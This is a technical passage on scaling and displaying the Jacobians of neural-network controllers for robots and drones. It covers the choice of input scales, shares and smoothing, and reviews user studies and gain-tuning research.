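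This scale shows how strongly the controller would react if each input reached the limit its designers planned for. It doesn't show how often that happens, so an input that rarely changes can have a long bar. Setting the limits also requires judgement, as Skogestad and Postlethwaite acknowledge, and two engineers may choose different ones.

| Scale | Lateral error | Heading error | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
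| None (metres, radians, m/s) | 11% | 87% | 2% |
| Standard deviation | 45% | 36% | 18% |
| Full range | 43% | 51% | 6% |
| Largest allowed or expected change | 33% | 53% | 13% |

On/off inputs need different treatment because a switch can't change by a small amount. *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests how actions respond to changed inputs by moving each continuous input by 1% of its range and each discrete input by its smallest unit. A display can do the same for a switch by running the controller a second time with the switch flipped and showing the actual difference in the actions.

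### Using the current value as the scale

Some methods multiply the derivative by the input's current value to get xⱼ Jᵢⱼ. For a linear controller with no constant term, these products add up to the action, so they look like a breakdown of the current command. If the robot is 0.3 m to the left of its path, points 0.1 rad to the left and drives at 2 m/s, the products are −0.03, −0.08 and 0.04 rad. Their shares by magnitude are 20%, 53% and 27%.

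When the robot is exactly on its path, the product for lateral error is zero, even though the controller would react to any drift. A display of these products would therefore be least informative about lateral error when the robot is following the path well. The product also depends on which value of the input counts as zero. If the input were the difference from a target speed of 2 m/s instead of the speed itself, the derivative would be the same, but the product would be zero at that speed.

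Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, used integrated gradients to rank the inputs of controllers for a simulated four-legged robot. This related method averages the derivatives between a baseline and the current input. Their baseline was zero, so an input at zero also gets no credit under this method.

Dividing the product by the action gives the elasticity:

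Eᵢⱼ = (xⱼ / aᵢ) Jᵢⱼ

An elasticity is the percentage by which the action changes when the input changes by 1%. It needs no separate scales and suits quantities that stay well above zero, such as flow rates or motor thrust, but it works poorly for steering, where the angle passes through zero. At a steering angle of −0.10 rad, the three elasticities are 0.3, 0.8 and −0.4. With the same derivatives and inputs but an angle of −0.001 rad, they would be 30, 80 and −40, and with the wheels straight they would be undefined. Elasticities give the same shares as the products above, because dividing a whole row by the same number doesn't change its proportions.

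### A scaler inside the network

If the software standardises the inputs before the first layer, the network's derivatives already include the factor σⱼ. Multiplying them by σⱼ again gives Jᵢⱼσⱼ². In the steering example, this mistake would change the shares from 45%, 36% and 18% to 53%, 4% and 43%, making heading error look almost irrelevant.

The scaler's σⱼ may also be the wrong one for a display. In reinforcement learning, it often comes from training data, collected while the robot was still wandering off its path and crashing. If lateral error had a standard deviation of 2 m in training instead of 0.5 m, and the other two inputs varied as they do now, its share would be 77%. It is safest to convert everything back to physical units and then apply the display's own scales.

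Inputs can also be scaled on physical grounds. In one version of their controllers, Yu and colleagues divided the contact force on each foot by the robot's weight and capped the result at one. The derivative with respect to that input is easy to interpret because it gives the response per body weight of force. Above the cap, however, changes in force no longer change the input, so the derivative with respect to the force itself is zero. A derivative taken with respect to the capped input would not show this.

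### What shares leave out

With scaled entries, the formula for a share is

shareᵢⱼ = |Nᵢⱼ| / Σₖ |Nᵢₖ|

Shares are easy to read because they always add up to 100%, but they discard the sign and overall size of the effects. If every derivative in the steering example shrank a hundredfold, to −0.001, −0.008 and 0.0002, a typical change in lateral error would turn the wheels by 0.03 degrees instead of 2.9. With the standard deviations as scales, the shares would still be 45%, 36% and 18%, so the bars would look the same.

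A tanh at the output multiplies every derivative in an action's row by 1 − a², which is about 0.01 when the action reaches 0.995. This factor cancels in the division, so the shares don't show saturation. If the software clips the action instead, the derivatives are all zero at the limit and each share is zero divided by zero. The bars should then go blank, because holding the last values would suggest that the action still responds to the inputs.

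A simple remedy is to show the total, Tᵢ = Σₖ |Nᵢₖ|, beside the shares. In this example it falls from 0.11 rad to 0.0011 rad. The total is roughly the largest change in steering that the inputs could cause together if each moved by at most its scale.

An input's share can also change when the entry for another input changes. If the entry for speed rose from 0.02 to 0.11 rad, the share of lateral error would drop from 45% to 25%, even though the controller's response to lateral error would be unchanged.

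Dividing by the largest value in the whole run avoids both problems, because every moment has the same divisor. *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* suggests this to make scores from different step sizes more comparable, and Yu and colleagues use it for their maps of importance over time. The largest value isn't available until the run is over, but a live display can use the maximum from an earlier run.

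Before that division, Yu and colleagues subtract the average score over all inputs and time steps and set any negative results to zero. This makes the picture clearer but distorts the proportions. If three inputs had constant scores of 5, 3 and 1, the average would be 3 and the scores would become 2, 0 and 0, so the second input's share of the total would fall from a third to zero.

### Combining several actions

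A controller with several actions needs a scale for each of them as well. If rᵢ is the scale of action i, the formula becomes

Nᵢⱼ = Jᵢⱼ sⱼ / rᵢ

In matrix form this is R⁻¹JS, where S and R are diagonal matrices of the input and action scales. Skogestad and Postlethwaite scale their models of machines in the same way. Dividing by rᵢ doesn't change the shares within one action, but it matters when comparing or adding up different actions.

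Suppose the robot's controller also sets its acceleration. The table shows how much each action changes when an input changes by one standard deviation, ignoring signs, for a robot that can steer up to 0.5 rad and accelerate or brake at up to 2 m/s²:

| Input | Steering | Acceleration | Steering, part of limit | Acceleration, part of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral error | 0.05 rad | 0.05 m/s² | 10% | 2.5% |
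| Heading error | 0.04 rad | 0.02 m/s² | 8% | 1% |
| Speed | 0.02 rad | 0.60 m/s² | 4% | 30% |

Summing each input's unscaled Jacobian entries ranks speed first if steering is in radians, but lateral error first if steering is in degrees. After scaling, speed ranks first in any units, with a 34% share.

An input's derivatives need to be squared or replaced by their absolute values before they are added across outputs, so that positive and negative values don't cancel. Pizarroso and colleagues instead propose averaging an input's signed mean derivative over all the outputs. When a drone rolls to one side, it speeds up two motors and slows down the other two. If the derivatives are 0.3, 0.3, −0.3 and −0.3, their average is zero, although roll affects every motor. The standard deviation that accompanies the average would be 0.3, which would reveal the problem only to someone who looked at both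 numbers.

It is also better to add the scaled entries across actions before computing shares. Averaging the shares of separate actions gives each action equal weight, even one that is saturated and hardly responds to any input.

Summaries of the whole matrix also depend on the scales. O'Reilly's *Scaling Considerations*, from a process-control textbook, calls for scaling inputs and outputs to roughly equal expected ranges before a singular value decomposition, which finds the combinations of inputs with the strongest and weakest effects. The condition number is the ratio of the strongest effect to the weakest. In an example from *Multivariable Feedback Control*, a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1 has a condition number of 100, but rescaling reduces it to 1.

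The same book describes the relative gain array, a measure that does not depend on units. It multiplies each entry of a square matrix by the matching entry of the transposed inverse, which cancels the scales. Engineers use it to decide which actuator should control which measurement, by comparing an actuator's effect with and without the other control loops running. It would not help much with a live display, because most controllers have more inputs than actions. The array then requires a pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse of a non-square matrix. For a single action, each entry of the array is the square of the matching Jacobian entry divided by the sum of all the squares, so the units matter again. In the steering example, heading error's share would be 98% in radians and 2% in degrees.

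### Groups of inputs

A controller with dozens of inputs needs fewer bars than inputs, so a display may combine the three components of velocity or the angles of all the joints. Frohnert, Koridon and Polla (2025), in *Learning Minimal Representations of Fermionic Ground States*, did this for a network that compresses descriptions of quantum systems. They standardised the data, split the Jacobian into one block for each kind of input and computed

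r_g = ‖J_g‖ / Σₕ ‖Jₕ‖

where ‖J_g‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries in block g. Squaring prevents positive and negative entries from cancelling. It also makes the result independent of the choice of axes. If a drone's three velocity components share one scale, their combined bar stays the same whether the axes point north and east or along the drone's body.

The method of combining matters when the groups differ in size. Suppose a walking robot has 12 joint angles with scaled entries of 0.1 each, and one body height with an entry of 0.2. The joint angles' part of the total depends on the formula:

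| Method | Joint angles | Body height | Joint angles' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute values | 1.2 | 0.2 | 86% |
| Square root of summed squares | 0.35 | 0.2 | 63% |
| Mean of absolute values | 0.1 | 0.2 | 33% |

The sum of the absolute sensitivities to the joint angles shows how much the action could change if all the angles moved in the worst combination. The mean, which Yu and colleagues use, shows the effect of a typical joint angle. The square root of the sum of squares corresponds to the angles changing independently. A group of many weak inputs can therefore look dominant under the sum but minor under the mean.

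Groups of actions raise the same issue. *What Visual Representations Do World Action Models Need?* divides by √d, which keeps translation and rotation (96 outputs each) from scoring higher than the gripper (32 outputs) just because they have more outputs.

### Fixed data, a running window or design limits

The standard deviation and range have to come from recorded data, usually a fixed set of logs from normal operation that covers the speeds, loads and weather the machine will encounter. The scales then stay constant, so a bar in units of the action moves only when the derivative changes. But the logs go out of date when the machine is used differently, and an input that never varied in them has a standard deviation of zero, so it gets no bar.

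A running window recomputes the scales from, say, the last ten seconds. It adapts to new conditions, but it also makes the bars move when the controller's response is unchanged. Suppose the robot reaches a smooth stretch where the standard deviation of lateral error falls from 0.5 m to 0.2 m and the derivatives stay the same. The entry for lateral error falls from 0.05 to 0.02 rad. Its share drops from 45% to 25%, while heading error rises from 36% to 50% and speed from 18% to 25%. A viewer would probably conclude that the controller had started to rely on heading.

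The window also reacts slowly to unusual events. After a minute at constant speed, the standard deviation of speed is close to zero and the speed bar has vanished. If the robot then brakes suddenly, the bar returns only as new readings enter the window, although the controller could have responded to a change in speed at any time. A running window can be useful for studying how much each input contributes to recent movement, but the display should then show the scales too.

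Design limits need no data and don't change with the controller or the weather, so they are the best basis for comparing controllers, as long as every input has sensible limits.

### Which scale for which purpose

For a general live display, the best default is the standard deviation from fixed logs, with signed entries in the units of the action. If the display shows shares, it should show the total next to them. Other purposes call for other choices:

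| Purpose | Input scale | What to show |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the code, or comparing with hand-tuned gains | None | Raw derivatives with their units |
| Warning that the controller is too sensitive or not responding | Largest allowed or expected change | Entries as a percentage of the action's limit, without shares |
| Comparing two controllers | The same design limits for both | Signed entries, without shares |
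| Finding which sensor makes the action jitter | Standard deviation of each sensor's noise | Entries in the action's units |
| Seeing which input has the most leverage over its whole span | Range between the 1st and 99th percentiles | Shares and the total |
| Following a flow rate or thrust that stays well above zero | Current value | Elasticities |

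## Showing the result live

A normalised Jacobian is a grid of numbers that changes many times a second, so a viewer needs a picture to follow it during a run. The choice of picture affects which changes the viewer notices.

### Heat maps and bars

The most direct picture is a heat map with one row for each action and one column for each input. The software chooses a limit M, divides each scaled entry by M and clips the result to the range −1 to 1. It colours positive cells red, negative cells blue and cells near zero white. The colours change with every update, but the rows and columns stay in place, so viewers learn where to look. For the robot that steers and accelerates, the strongest colour would be in the cell that links speed to acceleration, because a typical change in speed moves the acceleration by 30% of its limit.

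A heat map works for up to a few dozen inputs. Hegre and colleagues' drone network needs 4 × 15 = 60 cells, which fit easily on a screen. The humanoid's 29 × 256 Jacobian would need 7,424 cells, too many to label, so its inputs would have to be grouped first.

People judge lengths more accurately than colours, so bars are better when only one action matters. The FAA's *Human Factors Design Standard* (2016), which the US aviation agency applies to its own equipment, puts zero at the centre of bar charts that show deviations in both directions. It also recommends bars over pie charts when people must judge sizes accurately. The bars should stay in a fixed order, because sorting them by size would make the names swap places whenever two entries were close. A viewer can't take in more than about 15 bars at a glance.

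For a very small network, a drawing of the network itself can serve as the chart. In *Cycling Neuroevolution* (2025/2026), a browser simulation by Andrew Davison of Imperial College London, virtual cyclists race over random hills. Each has a network with 12 inputs, 5 hidden units and 1 output, whose output changes the rider's power at every time step. The inputs include speed, remaining energy, the gradient of the road ahead and the distance to the nearest riders. After each race, the program creates the next generation from exact and slightly mutated copies of the ten leading riders.

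Clicking on a rider shows its network, where each input node turns red if it currently contributes positively to the change in power and blue if it contributes negatively. Davison notes that a good basic strategy is to ride hard uphill and recover downhill, so a viewer can check whether the gradient nodes turn red on a climb.

Davison gives no formula for "contribution", which could mean the derivative or the derivative times the input's current value. The product would be zero on a flat road, leaving the gradient node colourless even if the rider would push harder as soon as the road rose. A display should state which it shows.

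### Plots over time

Heat maps and bars show only the current values. A scrolling plot keeps the last ten or twenty seconds on screen, with one line for each input. The FAA standard recommends such trend displays when people have to follow changes over time. A map of the trajectory beside the plot, with a marker at the same moment in both, also shows where each change happened. For the toy robot, the line for lateral error would drop from −0.2 to −1.0 as the robot strayed past 0.5 m, and the map would show where it did so.

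More than five or six lines are hard to tell apart. With more inputs, each input can have a thin horizontal strip that scrolls sideways, with colour showing the size of its Jacobian entry.

Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, tracked the derivatives over a simulated flight. The aircraft crosses an area of 40 by 40 nautical miles and has to avoid a circular no-fly zone with a radius of 5 miles in the middle. At each step, a network scores three options: turning 5 degrees left, flying straight on or turning 5 degrees right. The researchers normalised the derivatives of the highest score with respect to the aircraft's position, heading and distance to the target, and the coordinates of the zone's centre.

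During the first 140 steps, the derivatives for the no-fly zone and the target were both noticeable. Those for the zone's coordinates peaked between steps 150 and 200, when the aircraft flew past the zone. From step 200 to step 315, the derivative for the distance to the target dominated. Mehmeti and colleagues conclude that the agent moved its focus from safety to its goal. Such pictures are commonly read this way. Atrey and colleagues found that salient areas served as a proxy for the agent's focus in all 46 claims they reviewed.

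The plots are weak evidence for that conclusion. The zone's centre was always at (20, 20), so the network never had to learn how to respond to a zone somewhere else. A unit that computes 0.1x + 1 and a unit that always outputs 3 behave identically at x = 20, but their derivatives are 0.1 and 0. The values plotted for the zone's coordinates may therefore be partly an accident of training. Scaling by the standard deviation would have removed both coordinates from the plot.

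The highest score also depends on how promising the situation is, so the derivative of the gap between it and the second-highest score would have been more informative about the turn.

### Colour on the sensed objects

Labelled bars don't work well for lidar or cameras, because "sector 7" or "pixel 3,912" means little to a viewer. Colouring the objects the sensor detects works better.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) added blue to the parts of the screen that affected a game-playing network's choice of move and red to those that affected its estimate of the situation's value. They found these parts by blurring one small patch at a time and measuring how much the network's outputs changed. With an 80 × 80 image and one patch for every 5 × 5 pixels, this takes 256 extra runs of the network for each frame. They chose this method over the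 Jacobian because they found that Jacobian maps of images were generally poor. A derivative can point towards a change in the pixels that has no physical meaning.

*Immersive Explainability* (De Heuvel, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the Jacobian for a simulated robot that viewers watch through a virtual-reality headset. The robot's network receives the position of the goal and 15 lidar distances, each the shortest in a 24-degree sector. It outputs a forward speed and a turning speed. At each step, the software computes the derivatives of the forward speed with respect to the 15 distances, takes their absolute values and rescales them into scores. Each object then gets a glowing white outline, which is thicker for higher scores.

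Dropping the signs lost little here, because most of the derivatives were zero or positive. A positive derivative means that the robot drove faster when it had more open space. Leaving out the turning speed is a greater limitation, because an obstacle that made the robot turn without slowing down would not glow.

An object hit by several rays gets the highest of their scores, so a wall hit by five rays with scores of 0.3 each glows less than a pole hit by one ray with a score of 0.4. Adding the scores would give the wall 1.5. Taking the maximum prevents large objects from glowing just because they are large, but the sum is closer to how the robot would react if the whole wall moved nearer.

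### Fixed and automatic scales

De Heuvel and colleagues rescale the scores at every step so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1:

g* = (|g| − min|g|) / (max|g| − min|g|)

The rescaling turns scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 into 0, 0.5 and 1, and it does the same to scores of 0, 0.01 and 0.02. The top-scoring object therefore glows at full strength even when the robot hardly reacts to anything, and the lowest-scoring object doesn't glow even when it has nearly as much influence as the top one. This was acceptable in the study because participants only had to rank the objects.

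On a fixed scale, a colour means the same thing throughout the run. The scale's limit, M, can come from earlier logs, for example as the 99th percentile of the magnitudes of all entries. However, entries above M all look alike, and very small ones fade to white. A thin border can mark the cells that exceed M. To see the small entries, the viewer can switch briefly to an automatic scale, as long as the screen then shows the current limit.

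Segmented bars can show the shares and the total together, and the FAA standard recommends them when people need both. In the steering example, segments of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.02 rad would form a bar 0.11 rad high. Segmented bars cannot show signs, however, so they can supplement signed bars but not replace them.

A bar can vanish because the action has reached its limit or because the network doesn't respond to its inputs in this situation. A small gauge showing the action within its allowed range lets the viewer tell which. If the network ends in a tanh, the display can also draw the derivatives from before the tanh as faint outlines to show how strongly the inputs are still driving the saturated action.

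### Smoothing and lag

Jacobian entries can flicker, especially when a ReLU network keeps crossing the borders between its linear regions. The usual remedy is an exponential average:

mₜ = (1 − α)mₜ₋₁ + αNₜ

Here Nₜ is the newest scaled entry, mₜ is the displayed value, and α is a number between 0 and 1. A smaller α makes the display steadier but slower to react.

Suppose a controller runs 50 times a second and α is 0.05. If an entry jumps to a new value and stays there, the display takes 14 steps (0.28 s) to show half of the change and 45 steps (0.9 s) to show 90% of it. A robot driving at 2 m/s travels 1.8 m in those 0.9 s.

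Short reactions suffer more. Suppose the robot has an obstacle sensor, and a branch swings past it. For 0.1 s, or five steps, the sensor's entry jumps from 0 to 0.40 rad. By the end of the fifth step, the average has reached only 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% of the true value, or 0.09 rad, and then it starts to fall. The viewer sees a faint bump that peaks just as the reaction ends. The table compares three values of α, assuming for the last column that the flicker is random and independent from step to step:

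| α | Time to show 90% of a lasting change | Peak shown for a 0.1 s reaction | Flicker that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.08 s | 97% | 58% |
| 0.2 | 0.22 s | 67% | 33% |
| 0.05 | 0.90 s | 23% | 16% |

An average can also show values that the controller never had. When the toy robot crosses the 0.5 m border, its derivative for lateral error jumps from −0.2 to −1.0. With α = 0.05, the display shows about −0.6 after 14 steps, which is not the correct value on either side of the border. If an entry alternates between 0.05 and −0.05 rad, its average stays within about 0.001 rad of zero, so the display shows almost no response when the response is strong. Averaging the absolute values would keep the response visible but lose its sign.

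A good compromise is light smoothing, with α around 0.2 at this rate, and a peak marker like the one on an audio level meter. The marker is a thin line that stays at the largest recent unsmoothed value for a second or two.

### Recording and slow replay

Even without smoothing, a live screen skips most of what a fast controller does. The drone's controller runs 650 times a second, so a screen that refreshes 30 times a second shows about one Jacobian in 22. A reaction that lasts ten control steps is over in 15 ms, so a screen that refreshes every 33 ms would miss it more than half the time. If the computer calculates every Jacobian, it can show the largest entry since the last refresh instead of the latest one.

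People are even slower. The FAA standard allows no more than one update a second for numbers that people have to read accurately, and recommends two to five a second when they need only a rough value or the rate of change. At five updates a second, the drone computes 130 actions between updates. Someone watching live may notice that the controller reacted to something, but will often need a recording to find out which input caused the reaction.

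The replay has to run 130 times slower than the flight to show every step at five per second, so one second of flight takes over two minutes to watch. A robot that acts 50 times a second can be replayed at a tenth of normal speed.

Standard robot software can already do much of this. *Recording and playing back data*, a tutorial for the widely used robotics toolkit ROS 2, explains how to record a robot's messages, pause playback, step to the next message and change the speed by 10% at a time. ROS 2 can also play several recordings together with the correct timing, so a log of observations can run alongside separately recorded camera images.

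The replay should feed the recorded observations into a copy of the network, rather than send the recorded commands to a simulator. In the tutorial, recorded commands drive a simulated turtle, which won't follow exactly the same path because small differences in timing affect it. Recorded observations give the original Jacobians at any playback speed. A replay can also smooth each entry over equal numbers of steps before and after the current one, which removes the lag, although brief peaks still shrink.

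### What viewers learn from such displays

De Heuvel and colleagues tested their interface on 24 people. Each person saw all four combinations of two features, the glowing outlines and a drawing of the lidar rays. Each of the 24 possible orders of these conditions occurred once. Each condition had 12 trials. In each trial, the robot drove among five obstacles for 3 s and stopped, and the display stayed on for another second. The participant then ranked the obstacles by their importance to the robot.

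The researchers compared each ranking with the order of the attribution scores using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The average was 0.52 with the outlines and 0.42 without them. Five objects form ten pairs, so if there are no ties, participants put about 7.6 pairs in the right order with the outlines and 7.1 without them. The difference was statistically significant but small, given that the outlines showed the scores that defined the right order. People could read the display somewhat better than they could guess the order without it, but the result doesn't show whether the scores described the robot correctly.

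Participants rated how well they could perceive, understand and predict the robot's behaviour on a scale from 1 to 7, but they never had to predict its next movement. The average rating was 4.6 with neither the outlines nor the lidar rays, 5.5 with either one and 5.6 with both. Showing what the robot sensed therefore improved the ratings as much as showing the derivatives did. Neither feature had a significant effect on trust.

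Studies that directly tested whether saliency maps help people predict a network's behaviour found little benefit. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) found that maps of the objects that mattered to a Pacman agent helped people predict its behaviour no more than plain screenshots did. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) found that maps for an image classifier helped people learn some of the features it was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images.

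Saliency maps did even worse when people had to identify an agent's goal. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained Ms. Pacman agents with four different goals, including losing lives quickly, and asked 100 people to identify the goal from an explanation. Participants were right 22.5% of the time with a saliency map, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, and 53% of the time with videos of similar moments from the agent's training. They were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers about the saliency maps, but only 24% of those 188 were correct. The map was designed to explain the agent's next move, so it is not surprising that it failed to reveal a long-term goal.

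There is less evidence on detecting faulty controllers. Greydanus and colleagues trained one Breakout agent to rely on a few "hint" pixels at the top of the screen, which showed an expert's next move, and a second agent with random pixels in the same place. The two agents played almost identically. Of 31 students, 11 correctly judged the second agent more robust after watching ordinary videos, and 18 did so after seeing the same videos with saliency maps. But the maps always came second, so some of the improvement may be due to seeing the agents again. The flaw was also easy to spot because the maps highlighted a part of the screen that should not matter.

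*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) reports a less encouraging result for image classifiers. The 54 participants in its study relied mainly on a model's predictions to judge whether it was defective, even when they could see attributions.

Other kinds of explanation have done better. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, describe an earlier experiment with a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship. The share of people who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90% after they viewed counterfactual states, which are game images altered so that the agent would choose a different action. They also report that people found faulty behaviour more easily when they could search an agent's behaviour with their own queries. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) tested such a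 tool on simulated cars that drove normally until a certain event and then, for example, tried to hit other cars. A live Jacobian display might give no warning of such a fault before the event.

None of these studies tested whether people can find a faulty controller with a live display of normalised Jacobians. Rachum and colleagues note that nobody has compared explanation methods on a controlled set of faults. They plan to give an AI coding agent deliberately broken controllers and one explanation method at a time, and to score each method by how well the repaired controllers perform. One planned fault is a temperature sensor in a simulated data centre that reads 5°C too high. If the false reading stays within the same linear region of a ReLU network as the true one, the Jacobian is the same for both, so the display would look normal.

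## What Jacobians have shown about real controllers

Researchers who differentiate their controllers have mostly recorded the Jacobian over many runs and averaged it afterwards, usually to learn which inputs to keep or how to improve the controller. Several then built the changed controller and measured how well it worked. Most of the evidence comes from simulated robots.

### A network that tunes steering gains

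In 2020, Hill and colleagues proposed reading the Jacobian at every forward pass. Their simulated car-like robot follows a path using a conventional steering law with two gains. The lateral gain sets how quickly the robot returns to the path, and the heading gain sets how strongly it corrects its direction. An expert had chosen fixed values of 0.2 and 1.0. The network instead outputs new values at every step, so the robot can, for example, return to the path more slowly when the GPS signal is poor.

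The network has three hidden layers of 40, 100 and 10 tanh units. Its inputs include the lateral and heading errors and their rates of change, the curvature now and one second ahead, the actual and target speeds, and the uncertainty of the robot's estimated position. The uncertainty comes from a Kalman filter, which combines sensor readings into an estimate and calculates a covariance matrix describing how far off the estimate may be. Hill, Lucet and Lenain (2019) had already used this uncertainty to vary the gains in *Neuroevolution with CMA-ES for Real-time Gain Tuning*.

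Hill and colleagues trained the network with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that tries many random variations of the weights and moves towards the better ones. Training minimised a time average of the lateral error, the heading error and half the steering angle, with both angles multiplied by the distance between the robot's axles to give metres. The test course had two lane changes, and the simulator added 1 m of GPS noise halfway along it.

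The study computed the derivatives of both gains with respect to every input at each step of the course, then plotted the mean and variance of each derivative in raw units. For both gains, position uncertainty ranked first, followed by the actual and target speeds, lateral error, heading error and curvature. The study also listed the curvature one second ahead because its derivative varied so much.

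Hill and colleagues compared this ranking with permutation importance, which requires no derivatives. Permutation importance shuffles one input's values across time in a recorded run, runs the network again and averages the absolute change in its output. The shuffled values are realistic but no longer match the other inputs. Both methods ranked the leading inputs in the same order, and Hill and colleagues concluded that the methods were equivalent.

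That conclusion is too strong. If an input's values follow a normal distribution and the network responds almost linearly, shuffling them changes the output by about 1.13 σⱼ|Jᵢⱼ| on average, where σⱼ is the input's standard deviation. Permutation importance is then nearly the same as a Jacobian entry scaled by the standard deviation, whereas the raw derivatives are unscaled. If Hill and colleagues had expressed the uncertainty in square centimetres instead of square metres, its derivative would have been 10,000 times smaller and it would almost certainly have ranked last. The permutation result would have stayed the same, so it is better evidence that uncertainty and speed rank highest.

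Both methods measure how much the gains change, not how much worse the robot drives. To connect the two, Hill and colleagues assume that the network's gains are nearly optimal, so any change in them is an error. Both rankings rely on this assumption, so their agreement is not evidence that it is true.

The derivative can be computed even for an input that stays constant during a run, whereas shuffling a constant input changes nothing. It can also be computed at every step, which Hill and colleagues suggest would allow real-time analysis of the network, but their results are averages over a run.

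### The speed derivative in the steering law

Hill and colleagues then put one of these averages to use. They replaced each fixed gain in the classical steering law with a gain that depends on speed:

gain = m·v + k₀

Here v is the speed, m is the mean derivative of the network's gain with respect to speed, and k₀ is a new constant that an engineer can tune. The steering law now works without the network but keeps a straight-line approximation of how the network adjusted the gains for speed.

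The table compares the three controllers' scores, where lower is better. The last column shows the share of the network's improvement over the fixed gains that the modified law also achieved.

| Speed | Fixed gains | Network | Modified law | Part of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0.308 m | 0.291 m | 0.288 m | 118% |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.336 m | 0.325 m | 0.327 m | 82% |
| 2.0 m/s | 0.389 m | 0.372 m | 0.387 m | 12% |

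Hill and colleagues attribute most of the network's advantage to its adaptation to speed. The results at 1.0 and 1.5 m/s fit this explanation, but at 2.0 m/s the modified law was hardly better than the fixed gains. The modified law doesn't respond to position uncertainty, which may explain part of the difference.

Even the good results are hard to interpret. The largest improvement is only 6.5%, and the scores come without any measure of how much they vary between runs. Each run also had a single target speed, so v and the gains were nearly constant once the robot had accelerated, which took roughly five seconds. For the rest of the course, the modified law was therefore an ordinary steering law with two different fixed gains. Some of its advantage may come from the newly tuned constants rather than the speed derivative. A comparison with carefully retuned fixed gains would have settled this.

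Position uncertainty ranked higher than speed, but when Hill and colleagues used its mean derivative in the same way, the robot became unstable. They explain that the network responded non-linearly to uncertainty, so a straight line approximated the response poorly.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the network sets the lateral gain to 0.4 when the position is certain, lowers it at a rate of 2 per m² until the uncertainty reaches 0.1 m², and then holds it at 0.2. If the uncertainty is below 0.1 m² for 90% of the run, the mean derivative is −1.8 per m². If bad GPS raises the uncertainty to 0.5 m², the network still outputs 0.2, but a straight line with the mean derivative as its slope gives 0.4 − 1.8 × 0.5 = −0.5. A negative lateral gain steers the robot away from the path, and does so more sharply the further it strays.

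The variance of the derivative would give little warning here. Its standard deviation would be 0.6 per m², only a third of the mean, because the robot spends so little time where the derivative is zero. A scrolling plot would be more useful because it would show the entry dropping to zero as soon as the GPS failed. Hill and colleagues consider the method better at showing what matters for control than at producing a new control law, which they would rather derive from a model of the robot.

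### Two inputs with 40% of the importance

The group also tested a gain-tuning network on a real agricultural robot (*Online gain setting method for path tracking using CMA-ES*). *Online Tuning of Control Parameters for Off-Road Mobile Robots* (Hill, Laneurit and colleagues, 2022) then compared two automatic tuners, one that calculates the gains from a model of the robot's grip and speed and one that uses a neural network.

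The group examined input importance again in *Online Gain Tuning Using Neural Networks* (Hill, Laneurit and colleagues, 2022). The network now had 23 inputs and about 15,000 parameters, and it set two gains and a prediction horizon, which is how many seconds ahead the steering law predicts. The rates of change of the heading and lateral errors together accounted for 40% of the variation in its outputs. The other inputs had roughly equal importance, or about 3% each. Position uncertainty ranked above the tyres' cornering stiffness, which the model-based tuner relies on.

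The 40% is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't say how the inputs were scaled. It refers to the 2020 method, which used raw units. If these percentages also used raw units, the heading error's rate of change could rank first partly because of its unit. The paper presents the percentages as a chart, without a live display. In the journal's peer-review record, Hill, Laneurit and colleagues say they analysed simulated runs because these covered more of the robot's possible speeds and movements.

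In simulation, the average area between the robot's track and the path was 6.9 m² with the network tuner, 9.5 m² with the model-based tuner and 14.7 m² with fixed settings. Based on the importance chart, Hill, Laneurit and colleagues attribute the network's lead over the model-based tuner to its wider use of the inputs, including position uncertainty, when grip and sensor accuracy change. They did not retrain the network without these inputs, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

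The test on a real robot was inconclusive. A 420 kg vehicle drove at 3 m/s over concrete and grass with fairly good grip. The error areas were 17.7 m² with the network tuner, 19.4 m² with the model-based tuner and 25.0 m² with fixed settings. But the robot started to one side of the path, and without this initial error the areas were 12.8, 13.0 and 12.7 m², so the tuners only helped while the robot was reaching the path.

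A second network, which set the steering angle directly, was too dangerous to test fully on the real robot. It produced what the paper calls "oscillatory positive feedback over the lateral error", meaning the steering made the error grow. A display might have shown this as a lateral-error entry with the wrong sign. However, the robot's steering took 0.45 s to respond, and a delay like that can cause growing oscillations even when every entry has the correct sign. The paper reports no derivatives for this network, so we can't tell which happened.

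### Choosing sensors for a walking robot

Yu and colleagues ranked a controller's inputs and then trained new controllers with only the top-ranked inputs. They simulated the four-legged A1 robot and trained separate policies for getting up after a fall, trotting and bounding. The policies received nine kinds of feedback, made up of 64 numbers in total.

They used integrated gradients instead of the plain Jacobian because an input can have a zero derivative at the current observation and still have changed the action compared with a baseline. They averaged the derivatives at 25 points, so each step required 25 Jacobians instead of one, and they summed each input's scores over the whole movement.

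Four kinds of feedback made up around 80% of the total for all three skills: joint positions, the direction of gravity relative to the body, and the body's linear and angular velocities. Base position, joint velocities, joint torques, foot positions and foot contacts made up the rest. The same four ranked highest on rough ground and at gait frequencies of 1, 2 and 5 Hz.

The scores also changed during a movement. As the robot got up, the direction of gravity mattered most while it rolled over, and joint positions mattered most once it was standing. During trotting and bounding, the highest score alternated between joint positions and linear velocity within each stride. A live display could show these changes, which are hidden by averaging over the run.

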